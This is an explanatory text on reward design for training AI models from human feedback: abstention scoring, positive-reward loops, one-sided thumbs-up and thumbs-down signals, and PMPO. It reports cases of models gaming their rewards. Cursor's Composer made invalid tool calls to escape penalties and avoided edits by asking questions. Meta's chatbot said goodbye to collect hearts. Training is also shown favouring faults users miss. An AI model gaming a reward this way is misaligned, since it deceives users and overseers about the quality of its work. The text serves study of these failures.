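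Under such a test, declining is never the best choice, because it always scores 0 and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give 0 for "I don't know", and state the threshold t in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9.

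A test can achieve the same thing by giving credit for declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that scores of 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer are equivalent to the version with a penalty. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. The shift doesn't change which choice has the highest expected score, because it applies to declining too. In the same way, adding 0.25 to each of Cursor's scores gives 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and 0.25 for showing nothing.

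A benchmark can affect a model's parameters indirectly if, as the 2026 paper argues, developers choose data, architectures and training methods by their effect on benchmark scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which a benchmark also serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether reducing hallucinations appears worthwhile. They had four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answer 4,326 factual questions. Each model then answered every question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But with a penalty of one point per error, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

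*Why Language Models Hallucinate* soon drew objections. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that rewarding abstention cannot cure hallucination, because a language model cannot detect that it lacks the facts. On this view, "I don't know" is one more learned phrase that the model produces in contexts resembling its training data. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) counts against the strong form of this claim. When Google's Gemma 27B was free to decline, it mostly did so once its confidence fell below about 39%, without being given a threshold. It was less good at following a threshold set in the prompt, giving its own confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight.

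*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower point that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucinations but do not separate the two empirically. The scoring argument shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how many real hallucinations come from the scoring.

It is also unclear how well models use a penalty stated in the prompt. The four frontier models did decline more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all of them scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Small models did worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining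 from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised the rate further, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon supplied the probability that a given answer was correct, so that the models only had to compare two numbers, they averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly.

These models had not been trained on the scores, so the result does not show that such training fails. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning gave direct control over the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut errors without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. The earlier experiments that Moon reviews had less success in training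 one model to follow many thresholds. In one, reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt did not make the model's decisions sensitive to it. In another, a single model responded only weakly to the stated penalty, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well at high penalties. Training can also produce a model that always declines to answer. For now, building a particular threshold into the reward is better supported than stating it in the prompt.

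### Tasks that the learner can prolong or cut short

A robot in a maze gets a score at every step, so adding a constant to each score changes the total by that constant times the number of steps. Suppose the shortest route takes 19 steps and a trainer judges every one. If good steps score 1 and others 0, the direct route earns 19 points, but a robot that wanders, with half of its steps good, passes that total after 38 steps and can go on earning. Steady positive scores therefore reward prolonging the task. If bad steps score −1 and others 0, the direct route earns 0 and the wandering robot loses an average of half a point per step, so steady negative scores reward ending the task.

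Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the first of these effects the "positive circuits" problem. If a loop of behaviour earns more praise than criticism each time round, a learner that adds up all future reward does best by repeating the loop forever. It will never reach the goal, however large the reward there, because reaching the goal ends the task and prevents any further reward.

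People make such loops likely by being generous with positive reward. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one had given more positive than negative reward, and the exception had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

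How severe the problem is depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much the learner values later rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 later rewards count as much as immediate ones. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages half a point per step is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points, which may be more than the learner can get by any route to the goal.

For the hill-climbing task, Knox and Stone ran reinforcement learning on 19 reward models learned from different trainers. All 19 led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents also collected more predicted reward when they ignored the goal than when they reached it quickly. However, these trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that also considered future reward.

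Knox and Stone (2014) dealt with that weakness in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, using one key for +1 and another for −1. Each robot learned with one of five discount factors (γ) while its trainer watched. Success fell as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 (83%) contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had given mostly negative feedback. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers became mostly negative. One trainer, whose robot used γ = 0.9, wrote that only the punishment key worked.

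In this experiment the reward model's target for a step without feedback was 0. That default helps create loops. If a trainer praises one in ten steps of a circling robot and ignores the rest, ten steps earn +1. With a default of −0.2, the same ten steps would earn 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8, so circling would lose points. But a negative default makes every way of ending the task attractive, including failure. If each step scores −1, falling into a pit after five steps (−5) beats reaching the goal after 19 (−19). Knox and Stone reject all-negative scoring for this reason. All-negative scoring works only if the designer knows in advance that every possible ending is a success.

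They tried two other remedies. Setting γ near 0 avoids the loops, but the trainer then has to teach every step, because the robot never learns the goal those steps lead to. The other remedy makes the task continuous, so that a robot that reaches the goal goes back to the start and keeps collecting reward. A constant c per step then adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the shift again doesn't change which policy is best.

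In the continuous version, robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, although the difference from smaller values was not statistically significant. They also learned more about the goal itself. Of the 19 that learned the task at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten starting points off the usual route, and nine found a way round a new obstacle. With γ below 0.9, none of the robots that learned the task got round the obstacle. When Knox and Stone added a pit closer than the goal, the continuous version again did significantly better than the version that ended at the pit or the goal.

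These results depend on the maze being small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every position many times a second. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that concentrated on positions near the robot, as learners in complex tasks usually must. It did much worse in the continuous maze, probably because general praise made familiar positions look better than unexplored ones. But a learner that is worse at maximising the score may do the task better when the score is wrong. In the maze with a pit and definite endings, the weaker planner beat the stronger one, and Knox and Stone suspect this was because it was less likely to find the loops.

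### Cases left out of the data

Teams often discard examples that look unusable, such as replies that the software cannot read. Discarding an example has the same effect as scoring its output exactly at the baseline, which gives it an advantage of zero.

Cursor discovered this with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turned users' reactions into rewards and could release an updated model as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first the team discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

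Broken calls can become more likely even if the update does not reward them directly. If valid attempts at a hard task score below the baseline on average, training makes those attempts less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls then become more likely.

The earlier proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged also fails here, because it sums over every possible answer. If the team drops the invalid answers, the sum becomes the gradient of the probability of giving a valid answer instead of the gradient of a constant. A positive baseline b then adds −b times that gradient to the expected update, which pushes the model towards invalid answers.

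In the running example, suppose the chatbot sometimes produces garbled replies, which the team discards. Good answers score 1, bad ones score 0, and the team uses the overall average of 0.7 as the baseline for every question. Valid answers average 0.9 on easy questions, which is 0.2 above the baseline, and 0.5 on hard questions, which is 0.2 below it. Training therefore makes garbled replies more likely on the hard questions. If this continued until only the easy questions got valid answers, the share of good answers in the data would rise from 70% to 90%, even though the chatbot would be giving garbled replies to half of its questions. A separate, accurate baseline for each question would prevent this, because valid answers to each question would then score the same as the baseline on average. Such baselines are hard to get when each user's request receives only one answer.

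Composer's other problem involved edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Training therefore taught it to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues do want it to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula. In effect, a question was Composer's equivalent of the empty screen, and its score was too high relative to that of a risky edit.

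Cursor argues that training on real users makes such behaviour harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want, and in both of these cases it did not. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the team was discarding those examples. Real use did expose the retreat into questions, but only because someone was watching the editing rate. The approach still produced gains in a comparison on live traffic, where users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and slightly more of the agent's edits stayed in the code.

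### Outputs that nobody judged

Cursor Tab gets a verdict on every suggestion it shows, since the user either accepts it or does not, but a chatbot user who presses no button has usually given no verdict. With the running example's reaction rates, a good answer averages 0.1 points and a bad one 0 when only a thumbs-up scores. When only a thumbs-down scores, a good answer averages 0 and a bad one −0.4. Adding a constant cannot turn one scoring into the other, because the gap between good and bad is 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Incomplete flagging therefore makes the choice between asking only for improvements and asking only for failures matter, even when the learner cannot decline, each task has a single step and the team keeps every answer in the data.

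## Asking only for improvements

A team that wants only positive feedback can ask people to mark outputs that are good, as with a thumbs-up button, or outputs that are better than before, as when an editor accepts a change to a draft. Early in training, people often mark the same outputs under either request. The marks differ more as the learner improves, because a good answer is no longer an improvement once the learner gives it every time.

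There are sensible reasons to collect only positive feedback. People can respond just to the outputs they like, which takes less effort than judging every one. Praise is also more informative. When the cartoon dog in Loftin's studies ran left, a reward identified the right direction, while a punishment ruled out only one of four. Loftin and colleagues add a claim from dog training that using only rewards causes fewer unintended side effects than punishing bad behaviour. This is weak support for using only rewards with software, since a language model cannot become afraid of its trainer. But penalties can have side effects in software too, as with the code-completion tool that does best by showing nothing.

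### What a thumbs-up button rewards

Suppose a thumbs-up scores 1, silence scores 0, and users never praise a bad answer. The average score of any style of answer is then

(chance that the answer is good) × (reaction rate for good answers)

Training maximises this product. If the reaction rate is the same for every good answer, as in the running example, the product is a scaled-down measure of quality. A low rate then means the team needs more data, but it doesn't change which style training favours. If users praise some kinds of good answer more readily than others, the product no longer measures quality alone.

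Suppose the chatbot can answer in two styles. Style A is brief and accurate, and style B is warm and chatty but less accurate.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is good | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-up | 5% | 20% |
| Average score | 0.045 | 0.12 |

Training favours B, although every thumbs-up in the data is correct. If annotators judged every answer, training would favour A, because 90% of A's answers are good, compared with 60% of B's. A's answers are 1.5 times as likely to be good, so training favours B whenever users are more than 1.5 times as likely to praise a good answer from B as one from A.

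How far the learner moves towards B depends on the penalty for leaving the reference model. If the reference model uses the two styles equally often, the ideal end point uses B for about 68% of answers when β = 0.1 and 99.9% when β = 0.01. In both cases, the change would look like a success on the dashboard. If a chatbot moved from an even mix to B alone, its thumbs-up rate would rise from 8.3% to 12%, while its share of good answers would fall from 75% to 60%.

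### Imitating the praised answers

A simpler method does without scores. The team collects the answers that got a thumbs-up and trains the learner to reproduce them, by maximising the sum of log π(y | x) over those answers. If the learner fits this data exactly, each answer's new probability is

π_new(y | x) = π(y | x) × (chance that y gets praise) / (average chance of praise)

Repeating the process with fresh answers applies the same multiplication again. Starting from an even mix of the two styles, the results are:

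| Rounds of imitation | Answers in style B | Good answers | Answers with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 88% | 64% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 11.6% |

Imitation therefore has the same bias as scoring praise as 1 and silence as 0. For small steps on fresh answers, the two methods make the same average update.

An answer without praise adds nothing to the sum, so training never directly penalizes it. It becomes less likely only because the praised answers become more likely. This protects the good answers that received no praise, which make up 73% of the unpraised answers in the even mix. But failures can persist. If users never praise any answer to a certain kind of question, such as one about drug doses, the data contains no examples of it and training does nothing to correct the chatbot's mistakes there. The learner also copies everything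 in a praised answer, including a wrong date that the user didn't notice.

Teams often combine imitation with a reward model. The learner writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the learner imitates the highest-scoring one. This uses the data more fully, because the reward model can score answers that no user saw, but it also strengthens the bias. Suppose the learner writes four answers, each equally likely to be in style A or style B, and the reward model always scores style B higher. The highest-scoring answer will be in style B unless all four are in style A, so 94% of the training examples will be in style B after one round, compared with 73% when the learner imitates the praised answers. If all four answers are bad, the learner will still imitate one of them. Requiring a minimum score avoids this if scores are comparable across prompts.

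### Meta's love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this kind of training on its Meta AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a response and choose a heart, called a "love" reaction. About one in 1,000 responses received one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may well give more hearts and return more often.

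The researchers trained the reward model on a million responses, labelling each one 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 otherwise, so a response the user didn't react to got the same label as one they disliked. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of responses with hearts in the training data to 10%. On later conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

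Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the best of four responses at each step. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both based on expert annotators' comparisons. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
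|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Because hearts are this rare, a 28% increase means only about 280 more hearts per million responses. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered one user's gibberish with repeated farewells. Because farewells have a high reaction rate, saying them more often increased the product that training maximises.

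The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. Even so, the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both versions. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave the most hearts.

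This is good evidence that training on a rare positive reaction produces more of that reaction. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts. The live test is much weaker evidence that the new versions served people better, because it measured the same reaction that training had targeted. The helpfulness score fell, but it is also a proxy, since it comes from a reward model. As with the thumbs data in ChatGPT, much depended on how strongly the other rewards limited the effect of the new one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye in the middle of a task.

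*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), another Meta project, used such reactions more cautiously to train the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user carried on chatting. They kept only the thumbs-up and carrying-on signals, and used them only to select responses for the learner to imitate. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

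### People often praise progress

So far the button has meant "good", but there is evidence that people use feedback to comment on progress even when nobody asks them to. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

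The researchers scripted all of the dog's moves. Each participant watched the dog behave in one of these ways for two rounds, and in the third round the dog always took the long route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. The table shows how they rated the first step of the third round.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating | Median rating |
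|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. A trainer who judged each action on its merits would have given the same rating in all three cases.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that this kind of feedback resembles an advantage rather than a fixed reward. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question, worth 2, 5 and 9 points, and that training moves it from always giving the worst answer to always giving the best one. The advantages change as follows:

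| How often it gives the best answer (otherwise the worst) | Average value | Advantage of worst answer | Advantage of middling answer | Advantage of best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| 90% | 8.3 | −6.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| 100% | 9.0 | −7.0 | −4.0 | 0 |

People praise the best answer less as the learner chooses it more often. They praise the middling answer at first and criticize it later, though its quality never changes. Once the learner is as good as it can be, every advantage is zero or negative, so a person who marks only improvements stops giving feedback.

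The dog experiment fits this formula only loosely. If the dog always takes the long route, that route has an advantage of zero, but participants gave it an average rating of −18.3. Under the formula, they should also have rated it lowest when the dog had been good before, but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly. Perhaps the people with the "alright" dog were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of correction. The results support the idea that feedback depends on earlier behaviour more strongly than the idea that people compute anything like an advantage.

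MacGlashan and colleagues point out that asking for improvements lets a trainer guide a poor learner at every stage, even if it never finds the right behaviour by chance. If people could only press a button for "good", a chatbot whose answers were all bad would get no feedback. The trainer can also give less feedback as the learner improves, without announcing that training is over.

### Using praise as an advantage

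COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. It assumes that the trainer has already subtracted the baseline, so it uses her feedback f directly as the advantage:

Δθ ∝ f · ∇ log π(y | x)

If f equals the advantage, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can't see the learner's probabilities, so she has to estimate its usual behaviour by watching it.

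When people flag only improvements, a missing reaction scores 0 and leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged, which is right for something it already does well. Any praise, however faint, makes the praised behaviour more likely.

This is not true of a learner that treats each flag as a measurement of a fixed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues showed the difference using TAMER, an older method that picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. They used many rapid rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

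The praise had lowered the prediction. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 10 points for staying and 6 for driving forward, and moves its prediction halfway towards each new reward. If the trainer then gives 1 point for staying, that prediction falls to 5.5, which is lower than the prediction for driving forward. So a trainer who praises less as the robot improves can make it stop doing what she taught it.

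In one simulation, a learner had to cross a small grid while avoiding a row of penalty squares, and the simulated trainer's feedback exactly equalled the learner's current advantage. COACH did best. In 29% of runs, TAMER made no progress in 100 attempts, and in 14% of runs, Q-learning, which treats feedback as reward to accumulate, still did badly after 100 attempts. But COACH is designed for this kind of feedback, and when the trainer instead gave a fixed reward for each correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The choice of algorithm should therefore depend on what people's flags mean.

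With COACH, the physical wheeled robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, also concludes that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward, but does not treat this as established for other signals that depend on the learner's current behaviour.

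Marking only improvements creates a further problem because it records gains but not losses. Suppose one way of answering always matches the chatbot's usual standard, and another is two points better half the time and three points worse the other half. The erratic way lowers the average by half a point, but it earns a flag on half its answers, while the steady way never earns one. If unflagged answers count as 0, training favours the erratic way. Using the flags as advantages doesn't help, since the losses are missing from the data. A learner that revises the same draft over several turns could even collect more flags by spoiling the text and then repairing it. If people also marked the text down when it got worse, by as many points as the repair gained, the loss would cancel the gain.

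### When the praise dries up

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an experiment from 2000 in which feedback from real users faded. Cobot was a software agent that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes it could introduce two people, comment on the mood in the room, start a word game, raise a topic or stay silent. Users could reward or punish it, and milder gestures such as hugging or spanking it also counted. Over five months it took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions.

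Cobot learned what its most active trainers wanted, even though its average reward fell over time, which would usually count as failure. One of these trainers, User M, clearly preferred a word game called a roll call, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose roll calls 99% of the time. User M still gave feedback less and less often. Isbell and colleagues conclude that once Cobot behaved as people wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

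They also suggest that people may have got bored. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and a feature that was exciting at first could become irritating. Tiredness is a third possibility. The dog experiment is evidence against tiredness as the full explanation, since participants in all three groups had given the same amount of feedback. So is an earlier finding, cited by Loftin and colleagues, that people may give more feedback again when a learner starts making mistakes. The Cobot data can't distinguish satisfaction from boredom, which matters because Cobot should carry on as before if users are satisfied but try something else if they are bored.

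When people flag only improvements, training can remove a feature they still like because they have stopped praising it. Suppose a chatbot starts putting a short summary at the top of long answers, and users praise 20% of these answers in the first month. Six months later they take the summaries for granted and praise only 2%. If the team retrains its reward model on the latest month, counting praise as 1 and silence as 0, summaries will score 0.02. A new gimmick that gets praise 10% of the time will score 0.1. If the chatbot can't do both, training will replace the summaries with the gimmick, and users might not notice until the summaries are gone.

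Praise fades most for the behaviour that people have come to expect, so the gap in reward between that behaviour and a worse one shrinks. When the gap reaches zero, the flags no longer favour the good behaviour, and any other reward that favours a different one can train the learner out of it. Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve this, because it changes the reward for every output by the same amount and leaves the gap as it was.

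People's standards may also rise during a single session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed feedback from 50 people who had guided learners in three computer games, including a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward a learner for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. Their plots show this inconsistency but don't rule out inattention as its cause.

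Their remedy is to compare scores only within a window of about five seconds, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window holds ten clips, which gives 45 pairs, and the method treats two clips as equal if their scores differ by less than 5% of the range. A reward model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on the raw scores when the feedback was of high quality. Pooling the models from all the evaluators worked more reliably. A product team can also test directly for shifting standards. The survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends measuring people's feedback throughout training, and a team can do this by repeating the same few outputs at different stages.

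### Approving changes one at a time

Some teams ask for improvements more formally by showing a person the old version next to a proposed change, which the person approves if it is better. This explicit comparison does not rely on a fading memory of the old version. But most changes to a system that already works well do not improve it.

Suppose 10% of proposed changes are real improvements. A reviewer recognises 90% of those, but also approves 20% of the changes that aren't. Out of 1,000 changes she approves 90 of the 100 improvements and 180 of the other 900. Two thirds of the changes she approves are therefore not improvements, although she judges 81% of all the changes correctly. In general, the share of approved changes that are real improvements is

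b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of improvements among all proposed changes, h is the chance that she approves an improvement, and f is the chance that she approves anything else.

| Improvements among proposed changes | Improvements she approves | Other changes she approves | Real improvements among approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 36% |
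| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 20% | 8% |

Approving fewer of the changes that aren't improvements greatly raises the share of approved changes that are, while catching every improvement hardly raises it. One way to approve fewer of them is to require a second reviewer's approval, which raises the share from 33% to 69% if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Reviewers are often misled by the same things, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, so the true gain would probably be smaller. As the system gets better, improvements become harder to find and the same reviewer's approvals become much less reliable, as the last row shows.

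Whether this does harm depends on the changes that get through by mistake. Suppose that, of the 900 changes that aren't improvements, 600 make no difference and 300 make things worse. If the reviewer approves 20% of each group, she lets through 60 harmful changes along with the 90 improvements. The system still gets better if the average harmful change does about as much damage as the average improvement does good, but it gets worse if the damage is more than one and a half times as large. One-sided review is therefore riskiest where a rare mistake can do great damage.

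An automatic reviewer can make the same kind of mistake. Nie and colleagues used reward models to compare each new version of their chat characters with the previous one, then tested the new version on live users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on user conversations preferred its responses 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two models' preference rates as a warning, and tries to keep the preference for any new version below 65%. The next three versions did well under this rule,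 but one failure is little evidence for choosing the exact limit.

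## Asking only for failures

Thumbs-down buttons, bug-report forms and safety reviews collect feedback only when something is wrong. This makes sense when faults are easier to recognise than good work. A user can see that a program has crashed, but confirming that it will never crash may take longer than writing the program.

### What a thumbs-down button rewards

Suppose a thumbs-down scores −1, silence scores 0, and users never complain about a good answer. The average score of any style of answer is then

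−(chance that the answer is bad) × (chance that a user notices the fault and flags it)

Training therefore minimises the product of the two chances. As with praise, the product measures quality alone only if people react to every style at the same rate. Otherwise, the learner can improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that fewer people notice.

Suppose the chatbot can answer programming questions in two styles. Style C is a complete program that the user runs at once, so most faults show up immediately. Style D is a general explanation whose faults may not show up for weeks.

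| | Style C | Style D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is bad | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a user flags a bad answer | 80% | 10% |
| Average score | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Training favours D, although its answers are three times as likely to be bad. This happens whenever users are more than three times as likely to flag a fault in C as a fault in D. If the reference model uses both styles equally often, the fully optimised model uses D for 62% of answers when β = 0.1 and 99% when β = 0.01. Switching completely from the even mix to D would cut complaints from 5.5% of answers to 3% but raise the share of bad answers from 20% to 30%.

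Training on thumbs-down clicks favours faults that people overlook. This is more dangerous than the similar bias of a thumbs-up button, which favours the kinds of good answer that people like to praise. Training does least to correct faults that nobody finds, such as an invented citation or a security hole, and the falling number of complaints looks like progress.

### Acceptable and excellent answers score the same

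Every answer without a complaint scores 0, however good it is. At the ideal end point of training, the probabilities of these answers therefore have the same ratios as under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives an adequate answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 20% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If users always flag the bad answer and β is small, training ends with the adequate answer at 75% and the excellent one at 25%, so the excellent answer is still a third as likely as the adequate one. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning tasks, where the ideal end point gives no incentive to change the ratio between equally correct answers.

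Real training can still change that ratio, for reasons unrelated to quality. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this with a small simulated learner that has three correct outputs. The learner produces one of them more often than the others, so that output receives the largest updates and ends up with nearly all the probability. In the example above, this would favour the adequate answer.

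### Where the probability goes

When training makes a bad answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and a bad answer, W, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The learner stores a number for each answer, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. An update on a sampled answer y with reward R adds R(1 − π(y)) to y's logit, where π(y) is y's probability, and subtracts R times each other answer's probability from that answer's logit. The table leaves out the step size, which is the same in every row.

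| Sampled answer and reward | Change for A | Change for B | Change for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| B, +1 | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| W, −1 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |
| Average effect of rewarding successes only | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| Average effect of penalising failures only | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

The last two rows weight each update by how often the learner produces that answer. These rows are identical, as were the average updates for the team whose annotators marked only good answers and the team whose annotators marked only bad ones. The updates match on average only if someone judges every answer.

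The individual updates are very different. Rewarding A pushes down the other good answer, B, more than the bad answer, W, because B is more likely than W. Penalising W pushes up both good answers. Once W no longer appears, training on failures stops, but training on successes keeps raising whichever good answer came up and lowering the other. These updates cancel out on average, but over a long run of small samples they tend to leave one answer dominant.

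Penalising a wrong answer raises the probability of the learner's other answers in proportion to how likely they already are, whether or not they are good. If a chatbot's two most likely answers to a medical question are both wrong, penalising the first makes the second more common. Training on failures therefore works best when most of the learner's other answers are good.

### Deriving an objective from failures alone

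Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive a training objective that needs only rejected outputs. Their method, PMPO, starts from accepted ones. Its target is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by the chance that each answer is acceptable:

q(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(accepted | y)

Imitating praised answers leads to the same kind of distribution. Training moves the learner towards it by maximising the average of log π(y | x) over answers drawn from q, in practice the accepted answers.

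The next step uses the fact that every answer is either accepted or rejected, so P(accepted | y) = 1 − P(rejected | y). Let Z be the share of the reference model's answers that people reject. Up to a constant factor, the objective becomes

E_ref[log π(y | x)] − Z · E_rejected[log π(y | x)]

The first average runs over all the reference model's answers. Apart from a constant, it equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Dividing everything by Z gives the negative-only objective:

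−E_rejected[log π(y | x)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), with β = 1/Z

The term for the reference model, a KL divergence, replaces the accepted answers. It runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. It averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes large when the learner almost stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives.

Without this term, the objective would have no maximum. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training could always raise the objective by making the rejected answers less likely. The objective would also be the same whether the probability taken from those answers moved to gibberish or to a good answer.

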